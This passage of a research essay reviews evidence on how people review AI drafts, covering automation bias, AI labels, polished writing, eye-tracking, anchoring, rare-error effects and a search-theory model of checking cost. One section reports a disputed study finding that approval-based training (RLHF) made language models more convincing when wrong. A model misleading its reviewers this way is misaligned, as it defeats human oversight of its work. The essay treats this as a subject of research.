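Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two sources of evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

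log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the problem than if they didn't. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own, so the two weights, *b* for the AI's and *d* for their own, are both 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias if *b* is larger than *d* and "automation neglect" if *b* is smaller, and their data fit automation neglect.

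Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. If the radiologist gives that evidence full weight, the odds are multiplied by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. If *b* is 0.5, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only 2 and ends up at 33%.

Too little weight alone would not explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that somebody who makes only this mistake is still better off with the AI than without it. But the radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, when both had looked at the same X-ray. If the AI was mostly responding to a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, its estimate might deserve a strength of only 1.5, and the right probability would be 27%. At 33%, the radiologist has then moved too far, despite discounting the AI. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

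In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that experts resisted good advice from a language model too. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with or without a verdict from GPT-4. In each set of 20 examples, the AI was right on 16 and wrong on four.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with the AI's verdict |
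|---|---|---|
| AI right: tutors | 75% | 79% |
| AI right: others | 78% | 87% |
| AI wrong: tutors | 48% | 34% |
| AI wrong: others | 46% | 25% |

The first column shows that the examples GPT-4 got wrong were also harder for people, who failed about half of them without AI. A real AI's mistakes therefore need their own baseline.

Tutors rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts than the others did (21% against 13%), and Chen and colleagues stress this underuse. But tutors also rejected more of its wrong verdicts (34% against 25%). Both groups were only slightly more likely to reject a verdict when it was wrong, by 13 points for tutors and 11 for the others, so the tutors were stricter without being much better at finding errors. Their training also gave them little reason to be more confident than the others, since the two groups did about equally well without AI.

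Always following the AI would have scored 80%, more than either group scored. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's work, points out that deferring to a more accurate system can be entirely rational. Deferring makes sense for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, but a reviewer employed to catch the AI's wrong answers, the other 20%, would catch none of them by always deferring.

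### Relying too much and too little

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A reviewer who can't tell when the AI is right will accept some of its errors and reject some of its good advice, as Chen's tutors did. The reviewer's readiness to defer determines which mistake is more common, and the experiments differed in several ways that could affect that readiness. None of them tested all of these differences together, so the explanations that follow are partly conjecture.

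People seem to defer more when they have no answer of their own. That fits the film questions and the aneurysm study, in which the least experienced radiologists changed their minds most. It also fits the trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. According to Sánchez, the researchers who ran that trial suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they did not test this.

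Confidence is not a reliable defence, however. Agarwal's radiologists did worse with AI specifically in cases where they had been confident nothing was wrong. Kim and colleagues likewise found that most of the ratings that rose with the software were for arteries the radiologist had confidently called normal without it. The very experienced radiologists may have been protected by their ability to recognise a harmless loop, which is different from feeling sure.

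The form of the AI's output probably matters too. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability, which they had to combine with their own view, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave an explained answer that people could use as it was. Chen and colleagues tested part of this difference by adding written reasons to GPT-4's verdicts. With the reasons, tutors accepted 75% of the wrong verdicts instead of 66%, and rejected 16% of the correct ones instead of 21%. The reasons made tutors follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve accuracy. A drafted letter is more like the chatbot's answer than like a probability, and it goes out unless the reviewer changes or stops it.

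Finally, disagreeing can take more work than agreeing. In Agarwal's study, radiologists moved a slider whether or not they agreed with the AI. But a puzzle solver who rejected the chatbot's answer had to find another, and a doctor who rejects a draft has to write at least part of the letter. Both agreeing and disagreeing can also carry legal risk. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

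Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the software had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. One radiologist added that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, and that the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it. In such a case, the software changes what happens to the patient even though the radiologist's own judgement stays the same.

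## Do polished writing and an "AI" label make reviewers less critical?

Someone who reviews an AI draft usually knows that a machine wrote it, and the draft usually reads well. Either fact could make the reviewer less critical. People tend to confuse the two effects because real AI drafts have both features, but the remedies differ. A team could hide the AI label if the label is the cause, but that won't help if the cause is the polished writing, and it may remove the reviewer's only warning.

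To separate the effect of polished writing from that of an "AI" label, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed. It is much easier to put different labels on identical work than to vary a text's style without changing what reviewers believe about its author.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague and from an AI

Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, already marked 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half read that an AI grading system had. The mark was always either too harsh, for work with four right answers out of five that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work with one right answer that deserved a 2. A checklist on the screen showed which answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured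 how far it was from the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair mark | "A colleague gave the 5" | "An AI gave the 5" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 was too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 was too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the unfairness in place if they believed the mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, or 0.30 points, after controlling for the teachers' subject, region, age and other traits. Without these controls, the difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

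When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. This estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 points fairer under the AI label to 0.41 points less fair, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Still, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together.

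The mark of 5 was three points from the fair mark, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away, even with the checklist. Most of the unfairness that remained after review therefore had nothing to do with AI. The AI label made the problem somewhat worse, but clearly so in only one direction.

Why only harsh marks? Goulas and colleagues think that strictness makes a grader look competent, so teachers let a strict AI's mark stand, while a generous AI gets no such credit. After marking, the teachers had rated the grader's ability, fairness, sense of responsibility and so on. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted statistically for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. (The two overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.)

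The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark and may have been justifying their choice. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh.

The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, goes too far. These teachers deferred more to the AI grader, but on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, at -1.03 on a scale from -5 to +5. The press release also stresses that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI. That would fit the finding by Beck and colleagues that people with a low opinion of AI missed fewer errors, but Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates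 for some of these groups overlap.

The experiment included no correct marks, so we can't say whether the AI label made teachers worse at telling correct marks from incorrect ones or just more reluctant to change a mark from an AI.

### A test that varied both the author and the label

An AI label can also lower readers' opinion of a text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators of German academic theses preferred identical texts when they were labelled as human-written, even if the label was false. But judging a text's quality is different from deciding whether to correct it, and a reader could think less of an AI's prose without looking harder for mistakes.

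Hazra and colleagues varied both the real author and the label. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each. Participants earned a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. Some participants got the original abstracts of published papers, and others got abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Half of each group learned whether a person or GPT-4o had written them.

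| Average number of characters changed | Author not disclosed | Author disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written abstract | 245 | 211 |

When participants did not know who wrote the abstracts, they edited the AI's less, so the difference must come from the texts and not from a label. Participants also rated the AI's abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68 for the others), and they edited a text less when they found it readable.

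Disclosing that an AI was the author reduced editing a little further, but the drop could be chance. Disclosing a human author reduced it more, and that effect was statistically clear. Hazra and colleagues suspect that people hold back from rewriting text once they know another person wrote it.

Lighter editing of the AI's abstracts isn't good evidence of weaker checking, because the researchers planted no errors and the abstracts may have needed less work. Without disclosure, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants rated readability after editing, so some may have called a text readable because they had found little to change. Unlike everyone else, people with doctorates edited the AI's abstracts more heavily than the human ones, perhaps because smooth prose impresses people less once they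 know a genre well.

### Moses, Noah and a font that is hard to read

The usual explanation for why smooth prose persuades is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Readers can mistake this ease for a sign that a statement is true. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, who printed true and false statements in black or yellow on a white background. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow ones true at the chance rate.

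The classic experiment on noticing errors is in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008), which asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that the man with the Ark was Noah. The instructions warned that some questions might be faulty and told students to write "can't say" for those. Of the 17 students who saw the question in Arial, 15 answered "two", compared with eight of the 15 who saw it in a grey script font that was harder to read. Song and Schwarz then asked 60 students what had swallowed Joshua (the story is about Jonah), and the share who named a whale or fish was 47% with the easier font and 23% with the harder one.

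The harder font also led to fewer correct answers on one question. Students in the first experiment had to name the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. With Arial, 88% answered Switzerland, but with the script font only 53% did. The difficulty seems to have made students distrust their first thought, whether it was right or wrong. A reviewer who read everything with that distrust would miss fewer errors but would also doubt more sound work.

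The study had so few students that its result needed repeating. Kwon (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, repeated it online with 52 people. "Two" was the answer given by 92% of those who saw the easy font and 69% of those who saw the hard one. The difference was statistically significant, but would not have been if one more person in the hard-font group had answered "two". This time, the hard font did not hurt answers to the Switzerland question.

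Whatever effect a hard-to-read font has on the Moses question, it doesn't make people reason more carefully in general. An experiment with 40 people had found that such a font helped them solve the trick questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the type of puzzle that Shaw and Nave later used with their chatbot. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. According to The Learning Scientists (2016), the more than 7,000 people tested averaged 1.43 right answers out of three in the easy font and 1.42 in the hard one.

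A font is a crude stand-in for good writing. Song and Schwarz mention an experiment that varied the wording instead, in which people were more inclined to believe "woes unite foes" than the same claim without the rhyme. But believing a proverb is very different from approving a clear, well-organised letter that contains a wrong dose.

### Length, citations and the look of a finished document

AI answers also have features that make them look thorough without making them easier to read. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to favour long, formally structured answers with many references, even when the references were poor. They complained that one clear and complete answer was too brief. In the last round, one question was about a UNESCO charter on AI education that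 does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly pointed this out but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the field. None of the evaluators objected to the list, which Oliveira and colleagues considered misleading speculation.

This is weak evidence about reviewers in general, because all three evaluators belonged to the research team and nobody varied the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. The evaluators also disagreed considerably. For relevance, one evaluator gave an answer about a train journey the lowest score, another gave it the middle score, and the third gave it the highest.

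Larger collections of votes differ on how much people care whether a citation supports the claim. For *Search Arena* (2025), people chose between pairs of answers from AI systems that search the web. An irrelevant citation helped an answer win almost as much as one that supported the claim (the coefficients were 0.27 and 0.29). But *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found a clear preference for supporting citations, and length swayed its voters less than half as much. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers favoured fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. People who ask about research may be more used to looking at references.

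Votes on real answers can't isolate the effect of citations, because answers with more citations usually differ in other ways too. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes a more controlled test of answers with zero, one or five citations. One citation raised people's trust, and five raised it no further. People trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than those with valid ones, so their trust did not depend only on whether a citation was present.

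*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answer even when the answer was no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the adjusted explanations gave them new information as well as a new tone. Rhetoric alone may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

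People may also check AI work less when it comes as a finished product. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), published by the company that makes Claude, covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About one in eight produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In those conversations, users gave more instructions but questioned the results less than in other conversations.

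| Behaviour visible in the conversation | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | -3.1 points |
| Checking facts | -3.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | -5.2 points |

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. It also offers two mundane explanations that are just as plausible. Someone who asks for a web page may have few facts to check, and someone who asks for a program can test it by running it, which wouldn't appear in the chat. The comparison covers different tasks done by different people, so it can't isolate the effect of polish. The differences in checking are also small.

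### Did training for approval make wrong answers more convincing?

If people prefer long, confident answers, a model trained on their preferences could learn to write that way whether or not its answers are right. Many developers have used this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

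In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. The increase was 24.1% for questions about a long story and 18.3% for computer programs.

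Much of this may have been due to faults in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding right, which left the model being trained with little to learn except how to sound convincing.

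Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the setups with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, and training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers replied that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of their design, since human judges often lack the full text too.

The dispute isn't settled, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one setup and did not repeat the part with human judges. Nobody has shown that people would catch the corrected model's errors more easily. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has happened in products that developers optimised on user feedback. But the 2024 percentages are a poor guide to how convincing today's models are when they are wrong.

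### A rough proposal and a polished one

Atlassian, which sells software for writing and sharing documents at work, tested how polish affects review by planting the same two flaws in a rough and a polished version of one proposal. It has published an outline of the method. In the study, 903 office workers reviewed a colleague's proposal to reduce requests to the IT help desk by building a self-help site. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of help desk requests.

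One group read a rough version, another read a version polished with AI, and a third read the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. People who read the polished version without the note were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan than those who read the rough version, and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success.

Atlassian gives no margins of error or underlying rates, so the 22% could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to 8%. An AI model also classified the reviewers' written comments. Reviewers of the polished version were 18% less willing to give feedback, so some may have noticed a flaw without mentioning it.

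People spent 62% more time reviewing the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, which suggests that ease of reading didn't cause the effect. Atlassian's definition of AI polish includes replacing plain words with business language, so the proposal may have looked better but been harder to follow. That difficulty might have led some reviewers to miss the flaws.

The effect of the "Early Draft" note also suggests that fluency wasn't why reviewers were less critical of the polished proposal. With the note, the share of people who considered the proposal highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers' willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough version. The note didn't make the proposal harder to read. Reviewers seem to have needed to know that the work was unfinished and that criticism was welcome, and the note gave them that information. Atlassian reports that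 the note almost entirely removed the effect of polish, but its figures for this measure attitudes, not the number of flaws people found.

So very little of the effect has been traced to fluency itself. The font experiments directly changed how easy the text was to read, but they used trivia questions and few people, and the much larger test with puzzles found no effect. Hazra and colleagues found that people edited readable text more lightly, but didn't know whether it contained errors. Atlassian did plant errors, and polish seems to have reduced criticism, probably because the proposal looked finished. A stronger test would give reviewers two letters with the same facts, length, layout and wrong dose, one written clumsily and one smoothly. It would also include error-free letters in both styles.

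## Where does a reviewer's attention go?

The office workers in Atlassian's experiment spent 62% longer on the polished proposal, yet they flagged fewer of its flaws. Reading time is easy to record but doesn't show how the reader spent it. Eye trackers give more detail by using cameras to work out where on a screen a person is looking. They record fixations, when the eye rests on one spot for about a fifth of a second or longer, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. People take in most of what they read during fixations. Software logs can also record which files or sources a reviewer opened.

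Even so, reviewers can look at an error without noticing it. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists who missed a cancer had never looked at the area around it in more than a third of cases. In the rest, they presumably looked there but either didn't recognise the cancer or dismissed it. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) described staying active without thinking much about the content. They may check only whether the output looks plausible or the app runs.

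### Longer looks at code with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026). The participants came from 20 organisations and averaged seven years of experience. The researchers asked them to imagine a company that let programmers use a chatbot called CodeForgeAI if they labelled the code it wrote. In two of the files, a highlighted comment attributed one or two passages to the chatbot and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

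CodeForgeAI did not exist. The researchers took the code from pre-ChatGPT versions of two open-source projects and added faults to it. Each passage carried the label for only half of the participants, so the label rather than the code must explain any difference between the two halves.

People looked longer at labelled passages, but only if the code took some effort to read. For one passage of six lines, the label added about five seconds, or a third, to an average of 15. For a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made almost no difference for very short passages.

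Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues tested this by measuring saccades, the jumps the eyes make, which are shorter when someone reads line by line than when they skim. The label did not change the length of the jumps, so the researchers concluded that reviewers had spent more time on the labelled code without inspecting it more closely.

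That conclusion relies heavily on a rough measure. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) had interpreted short saccades quite differently in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, as a sign of disorganised searching by a reviewer who distrusts the code. And a reviewer who reads a passage twice is being more thorough in the ordinary sense, even if the average saccade length stays the same.

Some of the extra time may also be due to the prompt rather than the AI label, since unlabelled code came without a prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and seven of them checked whether the code followed it.

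We also don't know whether the extra time helped anyone find a fault, because Khojah and colleagues did not score this and told participants that they would not. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but people may look longer at a bug because they have already noticed it.

Reviewers' beliefs about AI seem to affect what they look for. In the interviews, 20 participants said they applied the same criteria to all of the code, while 12 said they changed them. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, whereas those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI more could therefore spend several minutes on a passage without checking its logic, and miss an error there.

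### Two earlier experiments with programmers

Bertram and colleagues had ten students each judge six fixes to a charting program. The researchers randomly attributed three of the fixes to an older kind of automatic bug-repair tool and three to an invented programmer. The students spent about 350 seconds on each fix under either label. They correctly judged 65% of the fixes attributed to the tool and 60% of those attributed to the programmer, a difference that could easily be chance.

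But they spent the time differently. They looked more at the relevant code when the fix was supposedly Gilbert's, and more at the tests when it was supposedly the tool's. Tests are small programs that check whether the code works. Looking at them more could be a good or poor use of time, depending on the tests. Bertram and colleagues note that repair tools often produced fixes that passed the available tests without addressing the underlying problem.

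Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured both bug fixing and eye movements in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and repair bugs in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The half who were told that Copilot had written the code fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the others, and their total fixation time was 23% longer. Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 said they hadn't realised that an AI wrote the code.

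The informed group may have done better because they paid closer attention, but they also seem to have used Copilot more for help with the repairs. Every passage contained at least one bug, so we can't tell whether people who distrusted the code would also have changed passages that were correct.

The AI label was less helpful in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, where the Greek teachers corrected less of an unfairly harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. Where a label directs attention probably depends on what people already believe about AI. Scientific American describes a similar pattern in a Boston University experiment, in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students more likely to verify the summaries but did not significantly affect whether they checked the maths,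 and some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities before the experiment.

### Anchoring on a draft

A draft also directs attention. A reviewer who anchors on it starts from what the machine produced and searches too little beyond it. A programmer who compares code with its prompt, as some of Khojah's participants did, can find a mismatch between the two but not a requirement that is missing from both. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people who knew about Copilot spent 49 seconds reading the separate task instructions, while the others spent 67. They probably missed little, because the comments in the code mostly repeated the instructions, but comments in real projects rarely repeat the requirements so fully.

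Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, studied what people find when a machine has marked some things and overlooked others. Participants had to say whether an image contained a perfect T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. People working without a machine's help found about 74% of the Ts. Other participants saw images in which a machine learning model had supposedly drawn a box around each T. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made some wrong.

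With the boxes, people did better overall but found fewer of the Ts that the model had left unmarked. In one experiment, they found 67% of these Ts when the model was right on 80% of images, and 52% when it was right on 90%. In another, where unmarked Ts were the model's only errors, people found 37% to 48% of them. People were generally better at rejecting a box around the wrong shape, which takes only a glance, than at finding an unmarked T, which means searching the whole image.

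The comparison with people working alone probably exaggerates the harm. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 60% or failed simple attention checks, which removed more than a third of those who worked alone. With a model that was right at least 70% of the time, a careless participant could pass the 60% threshold by agreeing with every box, so the people who worked alone were screened more strictly.

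Instructions could redirect the search, but not always as expected. Some participants were told that correctly judging the images without a T mattered most. They spent longer on images without a box and found more of the unmarked Ts. When the model was right on 70% of images, they found 51% of these Ts instead of 28%. Telling people to look out for Ts the model had missed made no clear difference.

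Withholding an AI's prediction can also affect people's decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined clinicians' treatment decisions in cases where the AI's prediction was wrong. Clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong prediction, and 55% when the system withheld it. They were more likely to undertreat patients when the prediction was withheld, possibly because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

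None of this involved a written draft, so it is only an inference that a reviewer overlooks a missing sentence in a letter for the same reason. Fox and colleagues cite evidence against it from Biro's experiment, in which doctors caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates. However, we don't know how many of the missing warnings those doctors would have thought of without a draft in front of them.

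In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. Together the systems found 93 of the errors, and all seven they missed were deletions of passages from the papers.

### Attention over a long session

Attention can also fade with time. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report any jump twice the usual size. Detection fell by 10% to 15% within the first half hour, according to a blog post by Vivian Voss. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in many other tasks, usually in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, according to *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020). But the paper notes that many of these tasks are boring and undemanding, and leaves open whether the finding applies to a busy office.

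Another reason for doubt is that the jump of the clock hand was over in a moment, so anyone whose mind wandered missed it for good. A letter stays on the screen until the reviewer approves it, so a tired doctor can reread a paragraph if she notices that she didn't take it in. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, in which the image remains until the radiologist moves on.

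There is very little evidence from AI review. Khojah and colleagues found that the order of the files had no clear effect on how long people looked at the code, but the four reviews took at most 40 minutes and the study didn't count the faults reviewers found. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue, which is sensible but rests on an assumption about AI review rather than a test of it. A proper test would plant the same errors early and late in a long session of reviewing drafts.

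### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are rested and have no time limit. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found the effect in airport screeners and drivers.

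*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases contained cancer. Later, six of these radiologists read the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a single session.

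| | About 1% of cases have cancer (clinic) | 50% of cases have cancer (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in the number of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge can't easily explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake.

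When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they object. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises, while their sensitivity may stay the same. Evans and colleagues mention earlier laboratory work that fits this account, in which rarity did not affect how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones. Searching less can also be a reasonable use of time when there is little to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer also checked less when told that errors were rarer, though this is not direct evidence about people.

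People seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare, even if they often find other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a doctor who often corrects the tone of AI drafts, and occasionally a date, might still miss the one wrong dose that appears in a year.

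Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In one study from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorted images to produce training data for AI. When only 10% of the images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgements made misses more common, because most people had made the same mistake.

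It is unclear whether the effect extends to errors made by AI. Matzen and colleagues varied how often their simulated model was right, from 50% to 95% of images. People rejected nearly all of the boxes around wrong shapes when the model was often wrong, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time. That result is uncertain because each person in the 95% group saw only two images with wrong boxes, and because in two later experiments people caught more of the wrong boxes when the model was more accurate.

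In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues set the error rate of AI-generated diagrams at 10%, 30% or 50% for 577 people. But they measured how much people relied on the AI, not whether they noticed its errors, so the prevalence effect for written drafts is still inferred from other kinds of search.

Catch rates from experiments may be too optimistic if reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored contained an error, as did four of the 18 drafts that doctors reviewed in Biro's study. Errors in everyday work are often much rarer than that.

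### What happens when the model improves

The number of errors that escape review is the number of drafts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer misses. A better model lowers the second number but may raise the third. Suppose a clinic replaces its model with one that makes a fifth as many errors, and its doctors then go from missing 40% of errors to missing 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

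| | Old model | Better model | Better model, four times as many letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Share of wrong drafts missed | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Escaped errors | 400 | 120 | 480 |

With the same number of letters, the doctors now catch a smaller share of errors, but 280 fewer errors reach patients. The better model would let more errors through only if the share missed grew by a larger factor than the error rate fell. That didn't come close to happening in the mammography experiment. Cancers were about 50 times rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory, but radiologists missed only two and a half times as large a share of them. Biro's doctors already missed about two thirds of errors, so if the error rate halved, fewer errors would reach patients even if those doctors stopped checking altogether.

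The catch rate can also fall without any change in attention. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of figures that broke a definition. If 80% of errors were misspelt figures and 20% were figures that broke a definition, reviewers with those catch rates would catch about 72% of all errors. If a better model stopped misspelling figures but broke definitions as often as before, the same reviewers would catch 31%, because only the harder errors would be left.

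The last column of the table shows how the clinic could still end up worse off. Better drafts encourage people to use the model more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency where better screening halves the error rate but applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the clinic, errors fall from 40 to 12 per 1,000 letters, but 80 more faulty letters go out each year.

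## How much checking is worth doing, and what does misplaced trust cost?

When errors are rare or harmless enough, looking for them isn't worth the time. A doctor who spent an hour checking every appointment reminder would catch nearly all the errors, but she would be wasting her time. So a reviewer who checks less as the drafts get better isn't necessarily becoming careless. To judge that, we need to know how much checking was worth doing.

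In *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Solomon Lijo offers a way to work out how much checking is worth doing. Lijo treats review as a search for an error that may or may not be there, and measures every loss in minutes, including the time someone later spends dealing with a missed error.

### A formula from submarine hunting

Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the mathematics to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in an American naval research group that worked on antisubmarine warfare during the Second World War. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966.

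Koopman imagined a searcher moving around an area at random. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the formula by cutting the searcher's path into many short stretches, each with the same small chance of passing close enough to detect the target. Each stretch reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion, so the probability of success rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as the searcher crosses more water they have already covered.

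For a reviewer, the equivalent is the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes, if the draft contains one:

1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

Here *k* is the average time a reviewer takes to find an existing error. If *k* is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

The model also needs the error rate *q*, which is the share of drafts that contain an error. *R* is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found, and *c* is the time an escaped error costs later. Suppose that *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes, *c* is 600 minutes (ten hours) and *q* is 10%. A reviewer who checks for *V* minutes then has an expected total cost per draft of

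*V* + *qR* + *q*(*c* − *R*) × exp(−*V*/*k*)

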